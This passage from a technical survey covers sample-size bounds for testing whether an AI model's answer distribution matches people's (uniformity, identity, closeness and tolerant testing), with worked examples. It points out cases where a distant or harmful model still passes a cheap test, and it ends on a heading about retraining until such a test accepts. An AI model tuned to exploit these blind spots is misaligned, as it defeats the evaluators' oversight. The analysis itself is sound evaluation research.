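of each other. For 10,000 samples this is 0.21, so the two error rates of any test add up to at least 0.79, where blind guessing gives 1. To keep both error rates at 5%, any test needs at least 30,000 samples.

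### The actual number, and smaller error rates

Kipnis (2023), in *The Minimax Risk in Testing Uniformity over Large Alphabets under Missing-Ball Alternatives*, greatly narrows the range between 30,000 and 80 million. When n and m are both large, the best possible test has the same error rates as a test that distinguishes two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are u apart, where u is the ratio of gap to noise found above. The hardest alternative to detect raises or lowers the probability of every outcome by the same amount, with each direction chosen at random. The paper's simulations agree well with the formula at finite sample sizes.

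Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, uses this to plan sample sizes by requiring u to be at least z₁₋α + z₁₋β, where α and β are the allowed rates of the two errors. The calculation is nearly the same as for the pass rates in the previous section. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, it gives about 116,000 samples for error rates of 5%, 164,000 for 1% and 336,000 for one in a million. The estimate of 100,000 before constants is therefore a good guess for uniformity testing, but the general reduction, with its factor of 22, would need millions.

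Going from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles the sample. A majority vote over repeated tests, whose cost grows with log(1/δ), would triple it. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* gives the exact order of the cost:

(√(n·log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

An example with a large distance shows why the first term contains only the square root of log(1/δ). The uniform distribution on a million outcomes is at distance 1/2 from one that is uniform on a random half of them. With 2,000 samples, the chance of seeing no repeats is about 13.5% under the first distribution and 1.8% under the second. A list without repeats looks the same in both cases, so no tester can keep both error rates at 1%. These chances fall exponentially in m²/n, so m has to grow like √(n·log(1/δ)). The second term is the number of samples needed to tell a fair coin from one with bias ε, and it is the larger term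 only when n is small or δ is extremely small.

Which test is best also depends on δ. Counting repeats performs badly at extremely small error rates, because in rare samples many draws land on one outcome and the count becomes very large. The test based on observed distance doesn't have this weakness, so its sample size has a better order of growth. However, when Gupta and Price (2022) simulated both tests in *Sharp Constants in Uniformity Testing via the Huber Statistic*, with 10,000 outcomes, 10,000 samples and ε = 1/8, counting repeats failed 1.7% of the time and the distance test failed 3.3%. They propose a compromise that squares small deviations from the expected count but lets large ones grow only linearly. Over a wide range of settings, it needs √(n·ln(1/δ))/ε² samples with a leading constant of 1.

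### Choosing between two known distributions

If the evaluator knows that people follow either the model's distribution or one specific alternative, and knows every probability under both, the best method is the likelihood-ratio test. The evaluator divides each sample's probability under one distribution by its probability under the other, multiplies these ratios together, and compares the product with a threshold.

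Suppose an evaluator must decide whether samples come from the uniform distribution on a million outcomes or from a tilted one, and knows which half of the outcomes the tilted one makes more likely. With ε = 0.1, samples land in that half 50% of the time under the uniform distribution and 60% under the tilted one, so the evaluator only has to count how many land there. About 270 samples keep both error rates at 5%, and the number would be the same for a trillion outcomes.

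If the evaluator doesn't know which outcomes are more likely, the number of samples needed rises from 270 to 116,000. The √n comes from not knowing where the difference lies. Counting repeats shows only that there is a difference somewhere. Learning the distribution would also show where it is, but that takes a number of samples proportional to n.

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) describes how many samples are needed in general to tell two candidate distributions, p and q, apart. When both error rates are δ, the number is of order log(1/δ)/h², where h² = 1 − Σ√(p_i·q_i) is the Hellinger divergence between p and q. It doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. For two distributions at TV distance ε, h² lies between ε²/2 and ε, so the number of samples ranges from order 1/ε to order 1/ε². The lower figure applies when people sometimes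 give an answer that the model never gives. If they give it 10% of the time, 29 human answers will include it with 95% probability.

This comparison needs few samples, but it is rarely available for checking an imitator. An evaluator who suspects one specific failure, such as resetting passwords too often, can test for it with a few hundred samples, but a certificate has to rule out every distribution that is ε-far from the human one, including those nobody has thought of.

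### When the model is the known distribution

If the evaluator can compute an imitator's probabilities, the task is identity testing, and only people have to be sampled.

Suppose the test has 10,000 equally likely prompts, each asking for a number from 1 to 100. There are a million combinations of prompt and answer. The probability of each is 1/10,000 times the model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt, which a language model computes when it chooses its answer. If the constant for uniform distributions carries over, the evaluator would need 116,000 samples, or about 12 human answers per prompt. Checking a model that concentrates its probability on a few answers can take fewer samples. The evaluator must use the probabilities of the model as served.

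The evaluator needs the model's probabilities only for the answers in the human sample, not for all million outcomes. An outcome that nobody gives contributes mq_i to the statistic Z, so all the missing outcomes together contribute m times their total probability, which is 1 minus the total probability of the outcomes people did give. If a person gives an answer to which the model assigns probability zero, the evaluator can reject at once.

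Being able to read a model's probabilities is less useful when a grader sorts free-form answers into categories. The probability of a refusal, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of every text that counts as one, and nobody can list them all. The evaluator can instead sample the model many times. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (Bhattacharya and Valiant, 2018) treats identity testing as the limiting case where one of the two samples is arbitrarily large. Once the model's sample is of order n, the test needs only on the order of √n/ε² human samples, whereas with equal sample sizes that number grows like n^(2/3) for a fixed ε. Taking more model samples to reduce the number of human ones can save money, since a million model answers may well cost less than a thousand human ones.

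Kipnis describes another use of readable probabilities, for answers that are numbers on a continuous scale. Suppose a model predicts a full distribution over how long a person will take to reply to each message. For every real reply, the evaluator records the probability that the model gave to a reply at least that fast. If the predictions are correct, these values are uniform between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can sort them into equal bins and test for uniformity. Too few bins let opposite errors cancel within a bin, while too many leave too little data in each. For 5,000 replies, a TV distance of 0.064 and error rates that add up to 10%, Kipnis calculates a maximum of 303 bins.

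A model can pass this test without being close to the human distribution on every message. A model that ignores the message and always predicts the population's overall distribution of reply times also produces uniform values, so it would pass even if people answer urgent messages within a minute and all others the next day.

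## Sample cost when both distributions are unknown

An evaluator who cannot read a model's probabilities has to sample the model as well as people. From each side, closeness testing takes a number of samples of the order of

n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √n/ε²,

whichever is larger. For a million possible outcomes and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 215,000 and 100,000, so the evaluator needs about 215,000 human answers and as many model answers, ignoring constant factors. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts and 100 possible answers to each, that is about 22 human answers per prompt. Identity testing takes about half as many.

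Both formulas give n samples when ε = n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million outcomes. For larger ε, the first formula applies, and the test needs fewer samples than there are outcomes.

### How researchers found the bound

*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010, the journal version of a 2000 paper) gave the first tester whose sample size grows more slowly than n. For common outcomes, those with probability above (ε/n)^(2/3), the tester estimates both probabilities and compares them directly. For rarer outcomes, it counts how often two answers match. If people and the model have the same distribution, a human answer matches a model answer as often as two human answers match. If the distributions differ, a human answer matches a model answer less often than two answers from the same side match, averaged over the two sides.

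This tester needs on the order of n^(2/3)·log n/ε^(8/3) samples. Its growth with n is nearly optimal, but its dependence on ε is poor. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε^(8/3) is 464, while 1/ε^(4/3) is 22.

The 2000 paper also claimed that every tester needs on the order of n^(2/3) samples, but its proof had gaps. Paul Valiant's *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions* later developed the techniques for a correct proof. The argument uses the fact that renaming the outcomes in both distributions doesn't change the distance between them. In the worst case, a tester therefore loses nothing by ignoring which outcomes occurred. It needs only the number of outcomes that appear i times in the first sample and j times in the second, for every i and j.

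*Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) settled how the number of samples needed depends on ε, with a simpler tester and a matching lower bound.

### A statistic that requires neither distribution

Take m samples from each side. Let X be the number of times people gave a particular answer and Y the number of times the model gave it. Chan and colleagues compute

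Z = Σ [(X − Y)² − X − Y] / (X + Y),

where the sum covers every answer that occurred at least once. The tester accepts if Z is at most C√m, for a suitable constant C.

Let X and Y be the number of times an answer appears in the human and model samples. The squared gap (X − Y)² measures disagreement about that answer, but chance can make it positive even when people and the model are equally likely to give it. In that case, each of the X + Y occurrences is equally likely to have come from either side, like a fair coin toss. The squared gap between heads and tails in j fair tosses averages j, so subtracting X + Y from (X − Y)² brings the average to zero. This works whatever the answer's probability is, so the tester doesn't have to know it.

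Dividing by X + Y keeps common answers from dominating the sum. Without the division, the term for an answer that occurred 1,000 times would have a standard deviation of about 1,400 under equality, compared with 2 for an answer that occurred twice. With the division, no term's standard deviation exceeds √2.

An answer that occurred only once adds nothing to Z, since (1 − 1)/1 = 0. An answer that occurred twice adds 1 if both occurrences came from the same side and subtracts 1 if they came from different sides. So when answers rarely occur more than twice, Z is close to the number of repeats within a side minus the number of repeats across sides.

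If an answer's two probabilities p and q differ, and the answer occurred j times, it adds (j − 1)·((p − q)/(p + q))² to the test statistic on average. If the model gives an answer three times as often as people do, each occurrence after the first adds ¼ on average.

Here is the calculation for invented samples of 20 answers from each side.

| Answer | People (X) | Model (Y) | (X − Y)² | X + Y | Term in Z |
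|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 25 | 13 | +0.92 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 | 11 | −0.91 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | −1.00 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +1.00 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1.00 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| G | 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 | +4.00 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | | | +3.01 |

If the two distributions are equal, the standard deviation of Z for these values of X + Y is 2.99. The observed Z is only one standard deviation above zero, even though the model gave answer G five times and people never did. If all the counts were ten times as large, Z would be about 93 and its standard deviation 3.7, and the tester would reject.

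The required sample size comes from comparing the average of Z with its standard deviation. Chan and colleagues prove that when the distributions are ε-far, the average is at least 2m²ε²/(2n + m), after converting their distance measure to TV. When the distributions are equal, the standard deviation is at most the smaller of √(2m) and √(2n).

If m is much smaller than n, the average is at least about m²ε²/n and the noise is of order √m. For the average to exceed the noise, m^(3/2) has to be of order n/ε², so m has to be of order n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). If m is much larger than n, the average is at least about 2mε² and the noise is of order √n, so m has to be of order √n/ε².

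The TV distance between two sets of observed frequencies can be misleading as a test statistic. Bhattacharya and Valiant show this using the words that follow "wolf" in Google's collection of books. They compared a sample of 1,000 such words with a second sample of 50 to 1,000 words, drawn either from the same distribution or from the words that follow "fox", restricted to the 100 most common. Over much of that range, the observed distance was on average about the same in both comparisons, while a version of Z clearly separated them. As in uniformity testing, when many outcomes are rare, the observed distance between small samples is large even if the true distance is zero.

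### How common answers hide a difference in rare ones

The hardest answers to test are those common enough to repeat in the samples but too rare to recognize as common. An example adapted from the lower-bound proof by Chan and colleagues uses a pair of distributions over a million possible answers.

Suppose 90% of people's answers and 90% of the model's come from the same 200,000 common answers, each given equally often. People spread their other 10% evenly over 400,000 rare answers, and the model spreads its 10% evenly over a different 400,000. The TV distance between the two distributions is 0.1. The tester has to distinguish this pair from one in which the model matches people exactly.

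With 50,000 samples from each side, about 5,000 human answers and 5,000 model answers are rare. We expect about 62 matches between these rare answers if the model has the same distribution as people, and none if it doesn't. But we also expect about 10,000 matches among the common answers, with a standard deviation of about 120. When an answer has appeared once on each side, the tester cannot tell whether it is common or rare, so it cannot distinguish the 62 informative matches from random variation in the number of common ones.

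The statistic Z has the same problem, and more samples solve it.

| | 50,000 samples from each side | 215,000 samples from each side |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Z if the model matches people | 0 | 0 |
| Average of Z if the rare answers differ | 62 | 1,135 |
| Standard deviation of Z | 126 | 378 |
| Rate of each error, with the threshold halfway | 40% | 7% |

For this pair, 215,000 is a realistic sample size, not just an order of magnitude. Another tester might need fewer samples, and ruling that out takes a theorem about all possible tests. Valiant's theorem uses the number of repeats of each kind, such as answers that occur twice on one side and once on the other. If the expected number of each kind differs between the two cases by far less than its standard deviation, no test can reliably tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues check this condition for their pair and obtain a lower bound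 of order n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) on the sample size.

However, the constant in the proof is weak. The theorem applies only if no outcome has a probability above 1/(1000m), so in the example it can rule out only samples of up to about 215. Uniformity testing gives a much stronger minimum here, 30,000 samples for error rates of 5%. This bound also applies to closeness testing, because an evaluator who knows one distribution can always generate samples from it and run a closeness tester.

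The common answers make the difference hardest to detect when each appears about once in a sample. If they were ten times as probable, the tester would see each about ten times and could recognize them as common. Much rarer ones would produce fewer repeats and therefore less noise. Diakonikolas and Kane give a tester that adapts its sample size to the distributions as it draws samples. When outcomes have only two levels of probability, it needs fewer samples than the general bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, unless the common outcomes each have a probability near ε^(4/3)/n^(2/3), or about 1 in 215,000 in the example. If the model's distribution is roughly uniform, closeness testing takes about √n/ε² samples, no more than identity testing. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (2019) likewise points out that the uniform distribution is the hardest case for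 identity testing but not for closeness testing.

### What knowing one distribution changes

An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities knows which answers are common and can discount repeats among them. The model in the pair above gives zero probability to 10% of people's answers, so about 29 human answers are enough to tell the two distributions apart, as calculated earlier.

For other known distributions, the labelling described in the previous section removes the obstacle. Common answers get more labels, so they cause few repeats.

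Diakonikolas and Kane use the same idea when the distribution is unknown, but the tester then has to find the common answers by sampling.

1. Draw k samples from the model.
2. Give every possible answer one label, plus another for each time it appeared in those k samples.
3. Draw fresh samples from both sides, and replace each answer with one of its labels at random.
4. Compare repeats within each side with repeats across sides.

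As before, the splitting leaves the distance unchanged. It also limits the chance that two fresh model answers get the same label to at most 1/k, averaged over the random draw of the first k samples, however uneven the model's distribution is. The fourth step then needs on the order of n/(√k·ε²) fresh samples from each distribution.

With n = 1,000,000 outcomes and ε = 0.1, taking k = 10,000 requires a million fresh samples from each distribution, while taking k = 215,000 requires 215,000. The number of fresh samples equals k when k = n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), which gives the first formula in the general bound.

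Diakonikolas and Kane also showed that counting repeats can reach the optimal rate, which Chan and colleagues had doubted. Chan and colleagues had improved both stages of the method of Batu and colleagues, learning the common outcomes and counting repeats among the rare ones, but it still needed n^(2/3)/ε² samples, or a million in the example. They concluded that the two-stage approach probably couldn't do better and that the best rate needed a more direct statistic such as Z. The method used more samples than necessary because it estimated the probabilities of common outcomes, when splitting those outcomes was enough.

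### More model samples, fewer human ones

In the procedure above, the k samples that determine the labels all come from the model, whose answers are easy to collect. Drawing more samples at this stage reduces the number of human answers needed in the last step.

Bhattacharya and Valiant worked out this trade-off, but their theorem requires ε to be above n^(−1/12) in ℓ1 distance. At a TV distance of 0.1, this means more than 244 million possible outcomes, so the theorem doesn't cover the example. Diakonikolas and Kane removed the restriction, and Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, added the exact dependence on δ. With K samples from the model, where K is the larger sample, the number of human samples has to be of order

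(n·√(log(1/δ)/min(n, K)) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Without δ and constant factors, this is n/(√K·ε²) when K is at most n. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the formula gives these figures.

| Model samples | Human samples |
|---|---|
| 215,000 | 215,000 |
| 400,000 | 158,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the model sample reduces the number of human samples needed by about 29%, until the model sample reaches n. More model samples don't help after that, because even an unlimited supply would only let the evaluator learn the model's exact distribution, and identity testing would still require the same number of human samples. If that number is above 20,000, an evaluator who can collect only 20,000 human answers cannot make up the shortfall by running the model more.

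The hard cases used to prove the matching lower bound explain this limit. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the common outcomes shared by both distributions probability 1/K, so each appears about once in the larger sample. As K grows, these outcomes must be rarer to go unrecognized, and they cause fewer repeats in the human sample. When K reaches n, they are no more common than the average outcome.

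The best number of model samples to buy depends on the relative prices of human and model answers. If the constant factors are similar on both sides, moving from 215,000 to a million model samples requires 785,000 more model answers but saves 115,000 human ones. This lowers the total cost if a human answer costs more than about seven times as much as a model answer. An intermediate number can be cheaper still, but once a human answer costs 20 times as much as a model answer, the full million gives the lowest total cost.

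When the samples differ in size, Bhattacharya and Valiant rescale the counts in the statistic to make them comparable, which is enough for most sample sizes. Rescaling can fail when the model sample is close to n and the human sample is close to √n. A single answer that two people gave and the model never gave can then push the statistic to its threshold, and a few such answers may occur by chance. They add a check that weights each repeated human answer by 1/(X + 1), where X is now the number of times the model gave that answer, so a repeated answer counts for little if the model gave it often.

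An evaluator can also reuse the large sample. Bhattacharya and Valiant do this when they test whether a random process stops depending on where it started. They compare the process's distribution from each of n starting states with the average over all of them. Since the average is the same in every comparison, they sample it heavily once and take only about √n samples for each starting state, ignoring logarithmic factors. Similarly, someone comparing one model with the populations of five countries could draw a million model answers once and about 100,000 human answers in each country. An unrepresentative model sample could make several of the results wrong, but running each test with error probability δ/5 keeps the chance of any wrong result to at most δ.

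### Smaller error rates

The figures so far leave out δ. For equal sample sizes, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the number of samples from each side is of order

n^(2/3)·log(1/δ)^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) + (√(n·log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε².

Canonne and Sun (2022), in *Optimal Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions Made (Complex) Simple*, write this bound as the largest of the three terms. The table below uses that form for the equal-sized samples, with natural logarithms, a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, and omits constant factors.

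| Error rate δ | Equal samples, from each side | Human samples, with a million model samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 358,000 | 215,000 |
| One in a million | 517,000 | 373,000 |

Lowering the error rate δ from 1% to one in a million raises the sample size by 44% when the two samples are equal in size, and raises the number of human samples by 73% in the unequal design. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote would triple both. The first term, which contains the cube root, is larger at any practical error rate, because the second term overtakes it only when log(1/δ) reaches nε⁴. In the example, nε⁴ is 100, which corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10⁴³.

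To prove the bound, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced Z with a statistic that is easier to analyse. Adding up |X − Y| over all answers would not work by itself, because the total is positive even when the distributions are equal, and some unequal pairs give a smaller total than equal ones. They therefore draw a second sample from each side, with counts X′ and Y′, and compute

Σ (|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|).

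The last two terms measure how much two samples from the same source differ by chance. If the two distributions are equal, all four terms have the same average, so they cancel on average and the sum averages zero. Changing a single sample changes the sum by at most a small fixed amount. A standard inequality then shows that large deviations from the average are exponentially unlikely. A single sample can affect Z more strongly, so a similarly simple proof gives a worse bound for Z. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the Z-based tester is equally good at small error rates.

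The hardest step is to show that the new statistic has a large enough average when the distributions are ε-far. The original argument relied on special properties of Poisson random variables, and Canonne and Sun replaced it with a more direct one that works for a fixed sample size. They did not try to optimize the explicit constants in their proof, such as 1/8 and 1/40 in the lower bounds on each answer's contribution.

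## The cost of accepting a model that is close but not identical

No trained model imitates people exactly, so neither of an ordinary tester's guarantees covers a good imitator. Whether the tester accepts such a model depends on the kind of errors the model makes as well as its distance from people. One example is the uniformity test that counts repeats. With a million equally likely model answers, ε = 0.1 and 116,000 human answers, this test keeps both error rates at 5%.

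| How people differ from the model | TV distance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 95% |
| They give 1% of the answers never and another 1% twice as often | 0.01 | 50% |
| They give 2% of the answers never and another 2% twice as often | 0.02 | 5% |
| They give half the answers 10% more often and half 10% less often | 0.05 | 79% |
| They give half the answers 20% more often and half 20% less often | 0.10 | 5% |

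A model at distance 0.02 can fail as often as one at 0.10, while a model at 0.05 usually passes. The number of repeats depends on the squares of the differences, so a few large differences count for more than many small ones.

### Tolerant testing and distance estimation

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testing, with its two thresholds ε1 and ε2, to computer science in 2006. The statistician Ingster had studied a version of it in 2001. Particle physicists need it because they compare collider data with simulations of the Standard Model, their theory of elementary particles, and those simulations are slightly wrong. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* points out that rejecting exact equality then shows only that the data and simulation differ, which is not necessarily a discovery.

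One approach is to estimate the distance and accept the model if the estimate is below a threshold between ε1 and ε2. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, is the distance between the observed human frequencies and the model's probabilities. Suppose ε1 = 0.05 and ε2 = 0.1, and the model again has a million equally likely answers. Random variation in the counts inflates the plug-in estimate even with 25 million human answers, as it did in the earlier examples with small samples.

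| True situation | Average estimate, 25 million human answers | Average estimate, 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| People match the model | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Distance 0.05: people give 5% of the answers never and another 5% twice as often | 0.122 | 0.101 |
| Distance 0.10: people give half the answers 20% more often and half 20% less often | 0.117 | 0.105 |

With 25 million answers, the model at distance 0.05 appears farther from people than the one at 0.10. Subtracting a fixed correction for the scatter wouldn't help, because the scatter adds much more to the estimate for the closer model.

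Better estimators exist, but they still need a sample almost as large as the number of outcomes. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed in 2010 and 2011 that when ε2 is a constant and ε1 is half of it, tolerant testing takes on the order of n/log n samples, whereas testing exact equality with a known distribution takes √n. For a million outcomes, that means about 72,000 samples compared with 1,000, ignoring the dependence on ε2. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance*, extended the results on estimation to larger samples. They prove that, in the worst case, the typical error of the plug-in estimate is of order √(n/m), where m is the number of samples, and the best possible error is of order √(n/(m·ln m)). Up to constant factors, the best estimator is about as accurate with 25 million answers as the plug-in estimate is with 17 times as many.

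Their estimator uses the plain difference when an answer's human frequency is well above or below the model's probability. When the two are close, the sign of the difference is uncertain, and the sharp corner of |p − q| at p = q causes the bias, so the estimator replaces the absolute value with a polynomial that closely follows it. Counts give unbiased estimates of polynomials (for instance, X(X − 1)/m² estimates p², where X is the number of occurrences), but not of a function with a corner. A higher-degree polynomial follows the corner more closely but makes the estimate noisier, and a degree of order ln m balances the two. Jiao and colleagues also show that no method can match this worst-case error by first estimating the human distribution without regard to the model and then computing its distance from the model.

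### The price of tolerance

Canonne and colleagues worked out the cost for every combination of ε1 and ε2, up to a factor of log n. Let r = ε1/ε2². When the model's distribution is known, order

√n/ε2² + n·max(r, r²)

samples are enough, and the number required is at least of order

√n/ε2² + (n/log n)·max(r, r²).

When both distributions are unknown, the larger of √n/ε2² and n^(2/3)/ε2^(4/3) replaces the first term in each formula. The second term, the extra samples that tolerance requires, stays the same.

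Here are the figures for a known model with a million outcomes and ε2 = 0.1, before constant factors.

| ε1 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 172,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.02 | 390,000 | 4.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1.9 million | 25 million |

With 10,000 prompts, the last row corresponds to between 190 and 2,500 human answers per prompt, compared with about 12 for the test of exact equality. These figures are rough. The theorems use ℓ1 distance, and converting the thresholds before applying the formula would reduce the number of extra samples needed for tolerance by a factor of two to four. The upper bound also requires ε1 to be below some unspecified constant fraction of ε2. For a ratio as high as one half, a distance estimator like that of Jiao and colleagues gives an upper bound without the extra log factor, so the lower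 bound has the right order there.

Reading the model's probabilities, or sampling the model without limit, no longer reduces the required human sample by much. In the last row, that sample is far larger than the 100,000 or 215,000 samples that testing exact equality takes, even if the evaluator knows the model perfectly.

A model that concentrates its probability on few answers takes fewer samples to test. Canonne and colleagues give a version of the formula for each known distribution. The number of samples depends on how hard that distribution is to test, how hard it is to learn, and how many outcomes remain after dropping the rarest ones, up to a total probability of order ε². If only 30,000 of the million combinations of prompt and answer remain, and they are about equally likely, the bounds in the last row fall to about 90,000 and 770,000.

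### Why ε1/ε2² matters

The table of repeats suggests why the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the ratio ε1/ε2. If people never give a fraction ε1 of the answers and give an equal fraction twice as often as the model does, the number of repeats rises by a share of 2ε1. If people give every answer slightly more or less often than the model does, at a total distance of ε2, the number of repeats rises by a share of 4ε2². The nearby model then looks worse than the distant one whenever ε1 is above 2ε2², which is 0.02 for ε2 = 0.1.

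The tester of Canonne and colleagues limits this problem. It uses one half of the samples to compute a sum like the closeness statistic Z in the previous section, but replaces the denominator X + Y with a scaling factor f computed from the other half. Like X + Y, f is larger for common answers. When there are more samples than outcomes, f is also larger for answers with a large gap between the two counts, so a large gap adds to the total in proportion to its size rather than its square.

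The sample size follows from comparing the average total in the two cases.

| Up to constant factors | Fewer samples than outcomes | More samples than outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average if the distance is at least ε2 is at least | m²ε2²/n | m²ε2²/n |
| Average if the distance is at most ε1 is at most | mε1 | m^(3/2)·ε1/√n |
| The averages separate once m exceeds | n·ε1/ε2² | n·(ε1/ε2²)² |

(With very many samples, the entry at the top right grows more slowly, which is why ε1 must also be well below ε2.) Small differences spread over many answers still enter as squares, while a few large ones enter in proportion to their size, which is why the ratio ε1/ε2² appears. The test can be run without knowing ε1, and with more samples the same procedure tolerates a larger ε1.

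A small enough tolerance ε1 doesn't raise the order of the sample size. Setting each term that tolerance adds to the sample size equal to √n/ε2² limits ε1 to the smaller of 1/√n and ε2/n^(1/4). In the example these are 0.001 and 0.003, so the limit is about 0.001. That is ten times what earlier analyses guaranteed, but to benefit from it a model would have to be so close to people that paired answers could agree 999 times in 1,000. When both distributions are unknown, the basic test needs more samples and the limit rises to about 0.002.

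*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* restates the result as the gap needed between ε1 and ε2 for a fixed number of samples. With 25 million samples and a million outcomes, a gap of about 0.006 is enough if ε1 is at most 0.0002. The gap has to be about 0.1 at ε1 = 0.05 and about 0.2 at ε1 = 0.2, where testing is as hard as estimating the distance. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

The same paper finds that the choice of test affects how much error can be tolerated without more data. It studies a simpler problem, in which each of d quantities is measured with bell-shaped noise and the goal is to test whether they are all zero. A χ² test, which adds up squares, and a test that adds up absolute values are equally good at detecting differences from zero, up to constants. However, the test that adds up absolute values tolerates errors larger by a factor of d^(1/4), or about 32 for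 a million quantities.

### Two populations that look the same

The lower bound applies to every possible test. The proof uses two families of distributions, one close to the model and one far from it, whose samples are nearly indistinguishable.

Two cases from the opening table illustrate this on a small scale. In the close case, people never give 2% of the answers and give another 2% twice as often as the model does. In the far case, they give half the answers 20% more often than the model and the other half 20% less often. The evaluator doesn't know which answers are affected. Let V be an answer's human probability divided by the model's, for an answer picked at random. In both cases, V averages 1, (V − 1)² averages 0.04, and (V − 1)³ averages zero because the differences are symmetric. The expected numbers of matching pairs and matching triples among the human answers are therefore the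 same in both cases.

The cases first differ in the average fourth power, which is 0.04 in the close case and 0.0016 in the far one. To use this difference, the evaluator needs answers that occur at least four times. With 100,000 human answers, we expect 5.3 matching sets of four in the close case and 5.2 in the far case. Even the best test then has two error rates that add up to about 0.97, compared with 1 for blind guessing. Reducing both to 5% takes about 700,000 answers, six times as many as telling the far case from exact equality.

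The averages of V, V², V³ and so on are called moments, and the general proof matches far more of them. Canonne and colleagues draw each outcome's probability at random from one of two distributions that agree in their first L moments, with L of order log n (about 400 for a million outcomes, with the constant they use). The chance of seeing an outcome any given number of times is then almost the same in both cases. The difference is at most 1/(20n) per outcome, so all n outcomes together give a test an advantage of at most 1/20.

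The remaining step is to find how far apart the thresholds ε1 and ε2 can be while the moments still match. This optimization problem becomes a question of how well polynomials can approximate a function with a corner, which is also the difficulty that limits the estimators. Earlier proofs covered only thresholds that differ by a constant factor, where the problem has a convenient symmetry.

For many testing problems, an increase from √n to nearly n samples is about the largest that tolerance can cause. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* that tolerance at most squares the number of samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, for any property that is unaffected by renaming the outcomes, such as uniformity.

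Without that condition the increase can be much larger. *Identity testing under label mismatch* (Canonne and Wimmer, 2021) considers an evaluator who knows the list of probabilities is right but suspects that someone has mixed up the labels. Testing whether the labels are correct takes on the order of log²n samples, because the evaluator only has to group outcomes of similar probability and compare the group totals. A tolerant test needs nearly n samples, so knowing the probabilities is almost no help there.

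### Distances that make tolerance cheaper

An evaluator can still require the test to reject at TV distance ε but use another measure to define "close enough to accept." *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* compares the possible measures for a constant ε.

| The tester must accept if this is small | Model's distribution known | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | No extra cost | No extra cost |
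| χ²-divergence | No extra cost | n/log n |
| KL divergence, Hellinger distance or TV | n/log n | n/log n |

The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences in probability. A test can tolerate an ℓ2 distance of order ε/√n, or 0.0001 in the example, without needing many more samples. A model can meet this limit at a TV distance of 0.05 if its errors are spread evenly over a million answers. If it has the wrong probability for only two answers, each can be off by at most 0.00007.

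The χ²-divergence adds up (p − q)²/q over all answers, where p is the human probability of an answer and q is the model's. A test can tolerate a divergence of up to ε²/4, or 0.0025 when ε = 0.1, without increasing the order of the number of samples it needs. A model that misjudges every probability by 5% is just within this limit. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.2% of the time when people never do is also within it, since this adds only about 0.002. But if people give an answer 1% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time, that answer alone adds 0.98. The χ² limit therefore penalises a model much more for leaving out something people do than for adding rare behaviour, although the reverse would often be preferable for safety.

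Small χ² and KL divergences are nearly proportional to each other, so the researchers were surprised by how many more samples were needed when they switched from χ² to KL. Switching the measure used for rejection to KL is even worse, because no finite number of samples is enough for a tester that must reject whenever the KL divergence is large. An extremely rare outcome can make that divergence large.

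The evaluator can also restrict which differences count. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, replace TV with the largest difference that any rule in a chosen family can detect. Order d/ε² samples are enough, where d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its variety. The tester estimates how often each rule outputs yes on the samples and compares that with the rate for the model, so allowing a small difference adds little to the number of samples needed. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no graders and the model's yes rate on each is known. About 8,500 human answers are then enough to accept if the human and model rates differ by at most 0.05 on every grader, and reject if they differ by 0.10 or more on any, with a 5% error rate. The certificate covers only differences that one of these graders can detect.

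Assumptions about the distributions can also reduce the number of samples needed. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026) show in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* that for arbitrary distributions on the number line, no tolerant test beats blind guessing, whatever the sample size. But suppose an evaluator compares reply times and assumes that the longer a reply takes, the more likely it is to be the model's. Any difference is then greatest in the share of replies that take longer than some cut-off. Their test for this case needs about 14,000 samples from each side for thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 and error rates of 5%.

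If the assumption is false, the test still rarely rejects a close model, but it may accept a distant one. Shi and colleagues regard this as an advantage in privacy audits, where a false alarm can be worse than a missed violation. For a safety certificate it is a disadvantage, because the protection against accepting a bad model depends on the assumption.

### Retraining until the cheap test accepts

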